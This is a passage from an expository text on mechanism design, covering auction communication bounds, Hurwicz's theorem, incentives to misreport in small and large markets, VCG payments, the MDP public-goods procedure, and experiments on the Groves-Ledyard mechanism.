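| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 19 | 50% |

They also speed up the ascending auction in which n bidders take turns claiming items, which can take about n/ε turns if each claim raises a price by ε. In their version, all bidders without an item simultaneously name the item they most prefer at current prices, breaking ties at random, and each named item goes to one of the bidders who named it. The number of rounds needed to come within a fraction ε of the maximum then grows as (log n)/ε². With a million bidders and ε = 0.1, that is one or two thousand rounds instead of ten million turns.

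Dobzinski and colleagues present their results as support for Hayek's case for markets over central planning. The results, like Hayek's argument, count against a planning board that collects one report from each person, but not against Lange's board, which adjusts prices over many rounds.

*Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (Alon, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proved the first limit on what bidders can achieve in more than one round. In its hard cases, bidders belong to groups. Each group has a private block with enough items for all its members, but the members also like items in a few popular blocks that everyone else likes too. Bidders cannot tell from their own lists which block is private, so they must spend a round finding out, and inside the private block they face a smaller version of the same problem. Reaching a constant share of the possible matches, such as half, therefore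 takes at least on the order of log log n rounds if messages are short.

That left a wide gap, because squaring the number of bidders doubles log n but adds only 1 to log₂ log₂ n. Alon and colleagues conjectured that the known procedure, which takes about log n rounds, is already about as fast as possible. In 2017, *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness*, by Braverman and Oshman, raised the lower limit to log n / log log n, leaving only a factor of log log n between the limit and the procedure.

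The number of queries needed depends on whether the procedure can use randomness, as well as on the number of rounds. Nisan (2019), in *The Demand Query Model for Bipartite Matching*, shows that with n bidders a randomized procedure can reach 99 percent of the possible matches in about log n rounds of n demand queries each. A procedure without randomness cannot get reasonably close in a small number of rounds, even with n^1.99 queries per round. For an exact matching, *Nearly Optimal Communication and Query Complexity of Bipartite Matching* (2022) gives a two-party method in which total communication grows only slightly faster than n, but it may take n rounds. The best known method using demand queries needs about n^1.5 of them, or a million for 10,000 bidders, while the best known lower bound is about n.

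The same pattern holds for subadditive bidders who want bundles. Dobzinski and colleagues show that if all bidders simultaneously send one message of polynomial length, no procedure can guarantee more than about 1/m^(1/4) of the best total value for m items, whereas many rounds can guarantee half. Even with gross substitutes, where full efficiency takes only polynomially many bits over many rounds, a single round takes exponentially many. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) extends the limit for subadditive bidders to r rounds, showing that no procedure can guarantee more than about r/m^(1/(2r+1)) of the best total. Guaranteeing any constant share therefore takes at least about log m / log log m rounds. About log m rounds are enough to come within a factor that grows only as a power of log m.

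A single round can be enough if each bidder draws their subadditive values independently from a distribution that everyone knows. Dobzinski and colleagues cite an earlier result in which bidders work out one bid per item from their own values and the others' distributions, and the highest bid wins each item. On average, this gets at least half the best total. But when bidders' values are correlated, no single-round procedure with messages of reasonable length can guarantee a constant share of the best total, even on average.

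## Whether participants have reason to answer truthfully

The counts of bits and rounds in the last section assumed that agents answer truthfully. But on the shared link, the user who asked for 5/p instead of 6/p gained by understating demand. Agents can gain in the same way in any small market where the designer adjusts prices according to reported demand.

### Two traders and a false demand

In the earlier economy, trader one owns one unit of good 1, trader two owns one unit of good 2, and each spends half their income on each good. Here both have the utility √(x₁x₂), good 2 has a fixed price of 1, and the designer adjusts the price p of good 1. Trader two sells half a unit of good 2 whatever p is, while trader one asks for p/2 units of it. The markets clear at p = 1, where both traders hold half a unit of each good and have a utility of 0.5.

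Now suppose trader one answers every price as if they spent only a fifth of their income on good 2. They ask for p/5 units, so at p = 1 good 2 is in surplus and good 1 is in shortage. The designer raises p until p/5 equals one half, at p = 2.5. Trader one still gets half a unit of good 2 but gives up only 0.2 units of good 1, and their utility rises to 0.63. Trader two's utility falls to 0.32. The outcome is inefficient because, at the margin, trader two would give up to 2.5 units of good 2 for a unit of good 1, and trader one would accept anything above 0.625.

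The designer cannot detect the lie, because an honest trader with different tastes would give the same answers. Trader two can lie in the same way. If both claim to spend only a fifth on the other's good, p returns to 1, each trader sells 0.2 units, and both have a utility of 0.4, less than if both had been honest. Yet whatever share the other claims, each trader does better by claiming to want less of the other's good, until hardly any trade is left.

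### Hurwicz's theorem

Hurwicz proved in 1972 that no clever change to the rules can remove this problem entirely. In an exchange economy, no mechanism can have all three of these properties:

- Honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each agent's best choice whatever the others report.
- The outcome is always efficient.
- Nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed out, which economists call individual rationality.

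According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the proof needs only weak assumptions about tastes and technology. We stated the theorem earlier in terms of Nash equilibrium, but when agents report their utilities directly, that version agrees with the dominant-strategy version. Any report a rival could make is the honest report of some possible utility, so if honesty is best against every honest rival, it is best against every report.

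The sale of a single object shows the conflict. The seller values the object at 0 and the buyer values it at 10, so efficiency requires a sale. If the buyer claimed to value it at 1, a sale would still look efficient, but the price could not exceed 1 because a buyer with that value would refuse to pay more. The buyer would therefore gain by lying unless the price when both are honest is at most 1. Similarly, if the seller claimed to value the object at 9, the price would have to be at least 9, so the seller would gain by lying unless the price when both are honest is at least 9. No single price satisfies both conditions.

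*On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) considers economies that do not split into groups with no conflicting interests. It shows that any continuous mechanism in which honesty is dominant gives inefficient outcomes on an "open dense" set of preferences. This means that an arbitrarily small change to any preferences can lead to an inefficient outcome, and the outcome stays inefficient under small enough further changes.

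A designer who insists on honesty can fix the terms of trade in advance. For example, the designer could post a price of 5 and let the buyer and seller each accept or refuse. Neither side gains by lying, but they won't trade if the seller values the item at 6 and the buyer values it at 9. Barberà and Jackson (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, find that any rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy in an exchange economy must limit trade to a finite number of proportions fixed beforehand. This rules out adjusting prices until markets clear.

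### Does the theorem cover every mechanism?

Lancashire (2026), in *Beyond Hurwicz*, argues that the theorem leaves out a narrow class of mechanisms. Lancashire studies blockchains and similar networks, where no outside authority can punish cheating, and reads Hurwicz as showing that honesty requires one. In the proposed alternative, participants can use either the public system or private deals that rely on trust. They save money by dealing privately when the public system provides more security than they need, and they return to it and demand more when it provides too little. The system can therefore set its level of security based on these choices, without asking people how much they trust each other. Lancashire's example is a blockchain called Saito.

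This argument does not weaken the theorem for exchange economies, because the theorem is not about enforcement. A buyer who falsely claims to value the object at 1 still pays the agreed price, so even a court that enforced every contract perfectly would have nothing to punish.

A more complicated mechanism does not escape the theorem either. Suppose one always led to efficient, voluntary trades, and each trader had a plan that was best whatever the others' utilities. The designer could then ask traders for their utilities and carry out the matching plans for them. A trader who lied would get a plan that was available in the original mechanism and was no better than the one matching their true utility. Honest reporting would therefore be best in the new mechanism, and its trades would still be efficient and voluntary, which Hurwicz proved impossible. This argument is known as the revelation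 principle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that it also extends Hurwicz's result to agents who only expect honesty to be best on average, given their beliefs about others.

Lancashire cites work in which the principle fails, for example because agents disclose information privately or do not maximize expected utility, but does not show that any of these exceptions lets traders reach efficient allocations. The paper deliberately omits a proof that its mechanism has an equilibrium, because Lancashire thinks that treating trust as a variable in a model would destroy what it is meant to measure. Lancashire calls this "a methodological boundary, not an absence of rigor", but without that proof the paper has no result to compare with Hurwicz's. Lancashire accepts that the theorem is correct for the mechanisms Hurwicz analysed.

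### Why the gains shrink in large markets

The two-trader example looks very different with more people. Suppose there are n traders of each type and all but one are honest. The table shows the most that one trader can gain by claiming to spend a larger share of their income on their own good:

| Traders of each type | Best share to claim | Change in the price of their good | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
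| 1 | almost 100% | unlimited | up to 41% |
| 2 | 63% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 50.25% | 0.005% | 0.001% |

With ten times as many traders, a given lie moves the price about a tenth as much. The most profitable lie is then about a tenth as large, and the trader gains about a hundredth as much from it.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that the gain from manipulation goes to zero when an economy grows by replication, or when a growing economy approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices vary continuously with the economy.

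*Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) shows why the continuity condition matters, using a market for N units of one good. N − 1 buyers each want one unit and value it at 1, while the last buyer asks for 2 − p units at price p. If everyone is honest, the price is 1 and everyone gets one unit. If the last buyer instead claims to want a single unit, worth only one cent, the market clears only at a price of one cent or less, because the others will not buy a second unit at any price. A single buyer among a million can thus bring the price down from 1 to almost nothing, because the other buyers' demand does not change between those prices.

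Watt proves that if every buyer's demand responds to price by at least some minimum amount, one person's influence on the price is at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of participants. If buyers' tastes are random draws and demand responds enough on average, the expected gain from lying also shrinks at almost this rate. Azevedo and Budish give a more general guarantee, but under it the gain shrinks more slowly, at almost 1/√N. With 10,000 people, and leaving out constants, the two rates are about 1/10,000 and 1/100. Azevedo and Budish call mechanisms in which this gain vanishes as the market grows "strategyproof in the large", and include competitive equilibrium, double auctions and uniform-price auctions among them. They argue that designers should worry most about mechanisms in which people can still gain by lying however many take part.

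With infinitely many traders, each too small to affect prices, honesty is a dominant strategy and competitive equilibrium has all three of Hurwicz's properties. Hammond (1998) explains that finite economies in which honesty is exactly dominant cannot approach this ideal, at least if the rules treat everyone alike and meet some other conditions. The designer of a large market therefore has to accept that traders will have a small incentive to lie. In small markets the loss can be serious, and on the shared link it could reach a quarter of the total value.

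### Charging each agent for the loss to others

When utility is measured in money, a designer can make honesty dominant by charging VCG payments, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes to the others:

payment of i = (largest total value for the others if i were absent) − (total value for the others now).

Agent i's report does not affect the first term of the payment. Agent i's utility is therefore their own value plus everyone else's, minus that term. They want the designer to maximize the true total value, so they have no reason to mislead the designer.

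On the shared link, user two's utility would be 4 log 10 if alone and is 4 log 4 with a share of 4, so user one pays the difference, 3.67. User two pays 3.06 by the same calculation. If user one claims a utility of 5 log x instead of 6 log x, their utility after payment falls from 7.09 to 7.05. The designer collects 6.73 in total, compared with 10 at the clearing price.

VCG payments do not contradict Hurwicz's theorem, because they need not add up to zero. In the sale of the object, the buyer's presence does not make the seller worse off, so the buyer pays 0. The seller's presence gives the buyer a gain of 10, so the seller receives 10, which the designer must supply. As Watt notes, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved more generally in 1979 that with quasilinear utilities, no mechanism is truthful, efficient and always balanced. An auctioneer who owns the goods has an easier task,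 because the auctioneer can keep the bidders' payments and has no private utility to misreport.

### Winning units one at a time

Collecting full reports and calculating VCG payments would give up the advantages of an iterative mechanism. In 2004, Lawrence Ausubel published an ascending auction for identical units that produces the same payments. As the price rises, bidders say how many units they want, and a bidder "clinches" a unit at the current price as soon as the others no longer want enough units to use up the supply.

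Suppose there are two units. Bidder one values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, bidder two values them at 8 and 3, and bidder three wants only one unit, worth 5.

| Price | One wants | Two wants | Three wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | nobody clinches |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | nobody clinches |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | bidder one clinches a unit at 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | bidder two clinches a unit at 6 |

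When the price reaches 5, bidder one's rivals want only one of the two units, so bidder one gets the other. At 6, bidder two gets a unit for the same reason. These prices equal the VCG payments. Without bidder one, the others would get a total value of 8 + 5 = 13 instead of 8, a loss of 5. Without bidder two, bidder one would get both units, for a value of 16 instead of 10, a loss of 6.

If both winners paid the final price of 6, bidder one could pretend to want only one unit, and the auction would stop at 5. In Ausubel's auction, bidder one gains nothing by doing this, because bidder one already pays 5. The price at which a bidder clinches a unit depends only on the rivals' demand.

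Honesty is still not quite a dominant strategy here, because a rival might decide to keep bidding up to 9 if anyone asks for two units, and bidder one would then do better to ask for one. The usual standard for iterative mechanisms is therefore ex post equilibrium. *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) defines this to mean that honest answers are best for each agent whatever the others' utilities are, as long as the others also answer honestly.

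### When one path of prices reveals too little

When the items differ, the lowest clearing prices can be higher than the VCG payments. In our earlier auction of a and b, bidder two bought b for 7, but their presence reduced bidder one's value by only 12 − 8 = 4. By pretending to want only b, bidder two could have bought it for 4. This problem does not arise if each bidder wants just one item, because the lowest clearing prices then equal the VCG payments. Morimoto and Serizawa study this case without assuming quasilinear utility, and use their results to support the simultaneous ascending auctions that many governments run.

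One response is to run the ascending auction but charge VCG payments at the end. Gul and Stacchetti proved in 2000 that this does not always work, even with gross substitutes, because one ascending path of item prices may not reveal enough to calculate the payments. The example below, with three items, shows how the information can be missing. Bidder one can use all three items, and the others need only one each:

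| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder one | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bidder two | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Bidder three | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder four | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Bidder one always wants everything, two and three want a, and four wants b or c, so all three prices rise together. Bidders two and three leave at 5, and bidder four leaves at 10. Bidder one wins all the items. The VCG payment is the value the others could have got from the items, which is 19: 5 for a to bidder three, 4 for b to bidder two and 10 for c to bidder four. Bidder two asked for a at every price until leaving, and would have done the same if b had been worth 2 to them instead of 4. The payment would then have been 17, so the bids do not determine the VCG payment.

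A design that Ausubel published in 2006 also runs a separate ascending auction with each bidder left out in turn. Without bidder one, only a is in shortage, so only its price rises. At a price of 1, bidder two says that b would do just as well, which shows that b is worth 1 less to them than a. The designer can then work out the payment of 19. Other designs keep adjusting prices until they clear both the full market and every market with one bidder left out. Fadel and Segal credit Sébastien Lahaie and David Parkes with showing that finding VCG payments amounts to finding such "universal" prices.

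### Paying each agent what the others get

Fadel and Segal describe a much simpler way to make honesty an ex post equilibrium. The designer runs any procedure that finds an efficient allocation with honest agents, then asks each agent to report the value of their own part of the allocation. Each agent receives a payment equal to the sum of the values the others report. Each agent's utility is then the total value, so they all want the procedure to find an efficient allocation. With ten agents and values of 20 bits each, the reports add only 200 bits of communication.

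The drawback is the cost. In the auction of two identical units, bidders one and two win with reports of 10 and 8, and bidder three reports 0. The designer pays 8 to bidder one, 10 to bidder two and 18 to bidder three, for a total of 36, twice the value of the allocation. With N agents, the designer pays N − 1 times the total value. An agent's final report does not affect its own payment, so nobody gains by lying alone, but two agents who agreed to exaggerate would both gain.

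The designer can recover money by charging each agent a fee that does not depend on that agent's answers. VCG sets this fee at the most the others could get in the agent's absence, which is 13 for bidder one, 16 for bidder two and 18 for bidder three. The net payments are then 5, 6 and 0. The extra auctions are needed to compute these fees.

### What truthfulness adds to communication

If agents know one another's utilities, or learn how to respond to one another, the designer can settle for a Nash equilibrium in which messages need not be honest reports. Hurwicz's theorem does not rule this out, because each agent's best message can then depend on what the others want. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, calculate the smallest message space that makes competitive allocations Nash equilibria. With n agents and l goods, its dimension is roughly

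n(l − 1) + l/(n − 1).

The first term is how many numbers are needed to verify the allocation, and the second is how many more are needed to give agents an incentive to answer truthfully. With four goods, three agents need about 11 numbers instead of 9, and two agents need about 10 instead of 6. With a hundred agents, the second term is close to zero.

Ex post equilibrium is more demanding, and Fadel and Segal measure how many extra bits of communication it requires. In their example, agent one values an object at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and agent two values it at anything between 0 and 5. If both are honest, agent one can report their value in two bits and agent two can name the winner in one. But no payments can make agent one honest in this procedure. The designer never learns agent two's value, so agent one must face the same price whenever they win. If this price is 2.5 or less, agent one will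 claim 4 when their value is 3 and agent two's is 3.5, in order to win. If it is higher, agent one will claim 1 when their value is 2 and agent two's is 1.5, in order to lose. No procedure with three bits works, but five bits are enough, because agent two can then set agent one's price by saying which whole numbers their own value lies between.

Fadel and Segal also prove that the extra communication needed to ensure honesty is at most exponential. The designer can ask each agent to state in advance how they would answer at every point in the procedure. If the procedure takes b bits when agents are honest, these plans take at most 2^b − 1 bits in total, or 1,023 bits when b is 10, and they contain enough information to calculate suitable payments. In 2009, Fadel and Segal knew of no case in which ex post honesty required nearly this much communication.

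*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a separation. Bob has a private list of n zeros and ones but does not care about the outcome. Alice privately cares about two outcomes, i and i + 1, and the designer's rule uses the i-th entry in Bob's list to choose between them. If the list has a million entries, Alice can describe her preferences in about 22 bits, and Bob can then announce the result.

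To keep Alice honest, the difference between her payments for outcomes i and i + 1 must be almost exactly 2^i if the corresponding entry in Bob's list is one, and almost zero otherwise. These differences add up to the gap between her payments for the first and last outcomes, so that gap encodes Bob's whole list in binary. Calculating at least one of these two payments must therefore take about half a million bits or more.

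This example depends on payments with an enormous number of digits, but Rubinstein and colleagues report that Shahar Dobzinski and Shiri Ron found a similar gap without such payments by adding a third bidder. Rubinstein and colleagues also show that making honesty dominant can take exponentially more communication than making it an ex post equilibrium. In an ex post design, the designer can find the outcome first and then calculate the payments. This can fail when honesty has to be dominant, because a rival might use what an agent said in the first stage to change that agent's payment in the second.

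A designer who wants full efficiency can make honesty an ex post equilibrium by paying each agent the total value the others get, which requires only one extra number from each agent. These payments do not make honesty a dominant strategy, because a rival could base its number on what the agent said earlier. With bundles of items, full efficiency can also take an infeasible amount of communication even when everyone is honest. Procedures that settle for a share of the best total value often choose allocations in ways that no payments can make truthful. For example, no payments can induce honest bids if an object goes to the bidder who values it least, whereas charging the second-highest bid does so when the object goes to the bidder who values it most.

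Requiring truthfulness seems to cause a large loss in total value. Qiu and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that, for subadditive values, the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee only about 1/√m of the maximum total value for m items, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 items that is about 1 percent, compared with 50 percent when bidders are honest. Researchers have proved only in restricted settings that truthfulness causes any loss, so nobody knows how much of this gap better mechanisms could close.

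## Public goods: procedures that adjust quantities, and games whose equilibria people can learn

Everyone gets the same quantity of a public good, and one person's use of it leaves no less for the others, as with the lighting on a street. In the markets and auctions so far, a unit that went to one agent was no longer available to the others.

### One quantity and many prices

Suppose x units of lighting are worth 3 log x to agent one and 2 log x to agent two, and each unit costs 1. Agent i's marginal willingness to pay, w_i, is how much money they would give per unit for a little more of the good. Here w₁ = 3/x and w₂ = 2/x. Both agents enjoy every unit, so another unit is worth its cost as long as w₁ + w₂ is above 1. With N agents and a unit cost of c, the efficient quantity satisfies

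w₁ + … + w_N = c.

Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson's work of 1954. In the example, 5/x = 1, so x = 5.

A single price cannot lead the agents to this quantity. At a price of p, agent one wants 3/p units and agent two wants 2/p, so they never want the same amount. If each agent buys lighting at cost, agent one stops at 3 units. Agent two would pay only 0.67 for another unit and buys none, so the street gets 3 units instead of 5.

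At personal prices of 0.6 and 0.4, both agents would ask for 5 units, and the two prices together would cover the cost. This is a Lindahl equilibrium, the public-goods counterpart of a competitive equilibrium. But a designer who searches for these prices by trial and error has to learn each agent's price from that agent alone. So, unlike in a market for a private good, the gain from understating demand does not fade as the group grows.

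### Announcing a quantity and asking for prices

For a public good, the designer can announce one quantity and let agents reply with different prices, reversing the private-good procedure in which agents reply to one price with different quantities. Edmond Malinvaud proposed such a procedure at a conference in Brussels in 1969, and Dreze and de la Vallee Poussin (1971) independently proposed one in *A tâtonnement process for public goods*. Economists call it the MDP procedure after its three inventors. In *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, Andreff (2026) finds that Malinvaud built on Lange's market socialism and Walras's tatonnement, and that his models influenced neither French planning nor reforms in the Soviet bloc.

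The designer starts from some quantity x, and at every instant each agent i reports w_i. Writing x′ for the rate at which x changes and m_i′ for the rate at which agent i's money changes, the rules are

x′ = (w₁ + … + w_N) − c

m_i′ = −w_i x′ + d_i (x′)².

The quantity rises while the agents' total willingness to pay for another unit exceeds its cost, and falls when it is less than the cost. Each agent pays their full willingness to pay for every increase, or receives that amount as compensation for every decrease. Each also receives a share d_i of the surplus (x′)². The designer fixes these shares in advance, and they add up to 1.

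The payments always cover the cost, because the m_i′ sum to −(w₁ + … + w_N)x′ + (x′)², which equals −cx′ since x′ = w₁ + … + w_N − c.

If the agents are honest, no one's utility falls during the procedure. Measured in money, agent i's utility changes at the rate w_i x′ + m_i′ = d_i (x′)², which is never negative. This holds without quasilinear utility, because agents report what they would pay given the money they have at that moment.

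The sum of utilities therefore rises as long as x is changing. Because resources are limited, the sum is bounded above, so its negative can serve as a Lyapunov function, and x can settle only where x′ = 0. This equation is the Samuelson condition, which guarantees efficiency when utilities are concave.

The table follows the two agents from x = 2, with each getting half of the surplus:

| Quantity | w₁ | w₂ | x′ | Time | Paid by one | Paid by two | Gain of each |
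|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 5 (limit) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – | 1.96 | 1.04 | 0.79 |

Together the agents pay 3, the cost of the three extra units. Other shares would divide the total gain of 1.58 differently. Paul Champsaur showed in 1976 that a suitable choice of shares can lead to any efficient allocation that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. But the designer cannot choose shares to reach a particular allocation, because predicting where a set of shares will lead requires knowing the utilities.

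The guarantee that everyone gains depends on small steps. If the designer raised x from 2 to 3.5 in one jump and gave agent two only a tenth of the surplus, agent two would pay 1.28 for extra lighting worth 1.12.

### What agents gain by misreporting

Suppose agent i reports r_i instead of w_i. Their utility then changes at the rate

(w_i − r_i) x′ + d_i (x′)².

Honest reporting is the maximin reply, the one with the best worst case. If r_i differs from w_i, the others' reports could make x′ equal to −(w_i − r_i)/(2d_i), and agent i would then lose at the rate (w_i − r_i)²/(4d_i). An agent who reports honestly can never lose.

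An agent who can predict the others' reports usually does better by lying. Setting the derivative of the expression above to zero gives the best reply

r_i = w_i − (1 − 2d_i) x′.

With two agents and equal shares, 1 − 2d_i is zero and honesty is best whatever the other agent reports. With more agents, most have shares below one half, so they understate their willingness to pay while x is rising. Suppose three agents with equal shares value another unit at 2, 3 and 5, and that unit costs 3. If everyone is honest, x′ is 7 and each agent gains at a rate of 16.3. The agent who values the unit at 5 could raise their rate to 18.4 by reporting 3.25.

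Roberts, in *Incentives in Planning Procedures for the Provision of Public Goods* (1979), treats each instant as a small "local game" and asks what happens if the agents always play its Nash equilibrium. Adding up the best replies shows that

x′ = (w₁ + … + w_N − c)/(N − 1).

Misreporting therefore slows the procedure without changing its direction or stopping condition. With ten agents, x moves at a ninth of the honest speed. Each agent still gains, at the rate (1 − d_i)(x′)², so nobody loses by taking part. But the ranking of surplus shares reverses, because agents with small shares understate the most. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4.

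A different speed rule makes honesty a dominant strategy in the local game. Suppose x changes at a rate G(Z), where Z is the sum of the reports minus c, and the surplus Z × G(Z) is split equally. Honesty is best for everyone only if Z × G′(Z) = (N − 1) × G(Z), which makes G proportional to |Z| raised to the power N − 1, with the sign of Z. Fujigaki and Sato published this version in 1981. With the three agents above, the third agent gains at a rate of 114 by reporting honestly, 45 by reporting 1, and 81 by reporting 7.

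With this honesty, the designer can no longer choose the shares, and the procedure becomes extremely slow near the efficient quantity. With ten agents, x moves a billionth as fast when the remaining gap is 0.1 as when it is 1. Laffont and Maskin's *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods* (1983) describes the whole class of smooth procedures with local honesty and examines which of them balance the budget and resist cheating by groups.

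These results don't contradict Hurwicz's impossibility theorem, because the agents in these games look no further than the present instant. Patient agents can still gain by lying. In the lighting example with equal shares, honesty is agent two's best reply at every instant. But if agent two always reports 1/x instead of 2/x, the quantity approaches 4, and agent two pays 0.31 for extra lighting worth 1.39. Agent two's total gain is then 1.08 instead of 0.79, while agent one's falls from 0.79 to 0.39. The lie makes agent two's utility rise more slowly at each instant, but it increases the gain from each added unit.

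Despite these problems, the MDP procedure still has the advantage over VCG payments that an agent reports only one number about the current proposal. *An incentive compatible planning procedure* (1978) points out that mechanisms in the tradition of Clarke and Groves need messages that convey the relevant parts of an agent's whole utility function.

### A fixed game with an efficient equilibrium

Instead of adjusting a proposal, a designer can fix the rules of a game and let people play it repeatedly. In 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published the first such public-goods game with efficient Nash equilibria.

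Each of I people sends a number x_i, the amount they propose to add to the total X (it can be negative). If a unit costs q, person i pays

qX/I + (γ/2) × [((I − 1)/I)(x_i − μ_i)² − σ_i²].

Here μ_i is the average of the other people's messages, and σ_i² is their variance. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for proposing something different from the others, minus a refund that depends only on how much the others disagree. Total refunds equal total penalties, so the budget balances even when people make mistakes. The designer chooses the punishment parameter γ.

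At a Nash equilibrium, each person's marginal value equals their marginal payment, which is

q/I + γ((I − 1)/I)(x_i − μ_i).

When these are added up over everyone, the penalty terms cancel and leave q. The marginal values therefore add up to the unit cost for any γ, as the Samuelson condition requires.

Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, tested this game with five people, a unit cost of 5 and an efficient quantity of 5. With γ = 1, the equilibrium looks like this:

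| Subject | Marginal value at X = 5 | Message | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6.67 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The Groves-Ledyard game can leave people worse off than if they had stayed out, so Chen and Plott had to give every subject an initial endowment. With γ = 100, disagreement is so expensive that all five messages are about 1 and everyone pays about 5, including subject one, who dislikes the good at every level.

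### Why the equilibrium must be stable

An efficient equilibrium helps only if people reach it, and they begin without knowing one another's utilities. Suppose γ is zero, so the five people split the cost equally. Each has a favourite total and adjusts their own proposal to offset any change in the others'. If four people raise their proposals by 1, the fifth cuts theirs by 4. When all five react at once, the total moves about four times as far in the other direction.

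The penalty dampens these swings because it pulls each person towards the average of the others. If all the others raise their messages by 1, a person whose marginal value falls by k per unit changes theirs by

(I − 1)(γ − Ik) / (γ(I − 1) + Ik).

This slope is −(I − 1) when γ is zero and rises towards 1 as γ grows. It reaches zero at γ = Ik, and above that value people raise their messages when others do.

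A game is supermodular if messages have upper and lower limits and higher messages from others never lower anyone's best reply. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that many learning rules converge in such games. Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and each one's best reply is 20 plus half of the other's number. No best reply is below 20 or above 70, so players who learn from recent play will eventually stay within that range. Best replies to numbers in that range lie between 30 and 55, and best replies to those lie between 35 and 47.5. The range keeps narrowing toward 40, the only equilibrium. The argument holds for any learning rule under which people eventually stop making choices that do consistently worse than another choice against recent play.

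If a supermodular game has several equilibria, play ends up between the lowest and the highest. Mathevet (2010) therefore designs supermodular mechanisms that keep this range small. Without such design, many learning rules may all fail to converge. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated random games and found that cycles of best replies predict when six well-known learning rules will not converge.

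### Three sets of experiments

Chen and Plott ran their game with four groups of Caltech undergraduates. Each group played 30 rounds with γ = 1 and 30 with γ = 100, and half of the groups played the γ = 100 rounds first. The first five rounds of each set were unpaid practice. In this design the game becomes supermodular at γ = 18, so γ = 1 is far below the threshold and γ = 100 is far above it. Groups earned 91.1 percent of the maximum at γ = 1 and 97.7 percent at γ = 100. They also chose the efficient quantity more often and settled faster at γ = 100.

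An experiment with two values so far apart cannot show whether the threshold itself matters. Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested values around the threshold in a game about pollution rather than a public good. A producer's output harms a neighbour. The producer names a payment per unit to the neighbour, and the neighbour names a tax per unit on the producer, who then chooses how much to produce. Both pay a penalty if the two numbers differ. At equilibrium both name 16, the harm from one more unit. A parameter β sets the neighbour's penalty, and the game is supermodular when β is at least 20.

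The experiment had 324 subjects in 27 sessions of 60 rounds, with new partners every round. The table shows how often players were at or within 1 of the equilibrium number in the last 20 rounds, with the producer's penalty parameter held at 20:

| β | Producer exactly 16 | Neighbour exactly 16 | Producer within 1 | Neighbour within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| 18 | 13% | 20% | 46% | 61% |
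| 20 | 25% | 28% | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 22% | 32% | 44% | 65% |

Convergence improved greatly as β rose from 0 to 18, but raising it to the threshold or far beyond made no further statistically significant difference. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit from a game that is almost supermodular. Even in the best versions, many players were off the equilibrium, perhaps because a mistake of 1 cost them at most a cent and a half. Players who always chose the best reply to their partner's last choice would converge at every β in the table, including 0, so the poor convergence at 0 shows that this model of learning is too simple.

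Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, compared five public-goods mechanisms in the same laboratory setting. Subjects mostly chose the best reply to the average of the last few rounds, and a five-round average fit the data best. Play came close to equilibrium both in the Groves-Ledyard game and under voluntary contributions, where the equilibrium is inefficient. In an earlier experiment that Healy describes, earnings from voluntary contributions fell from 50 percent of the maximum in the first round to 9 percent by the fifth.

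In experiments, play did not settle in a mechanism that Mark Walker published in 1981. Its equilibria are Lindahl allocations, which leave nobody worse off than at the start, but because play was unstable, subjects often ended with less than they started with. Chen and Tang had found the same instability, and they conclude in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision* that designers must also consider how much people lose by straying from equilibrium.

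VCG payments were the most efficient of Healy's five mechanisms, although subjects reported truthfully only half the time. Most of the untruthful reports were close to ones that would have earned just as much as the truth against the other subjects' recent choices. Truthful reports were less common in other experiments, where the group only had to accept or reject a project. In one, only 10 percent of reports were truthful, and another raised this to 47 percent by giving subjects a table of payoffs. Truth was a dominant strategy in both, but people who learn from recent rounds have little reason to prefer it to other reports that earn the same.

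### Contraction instead of supermodularity

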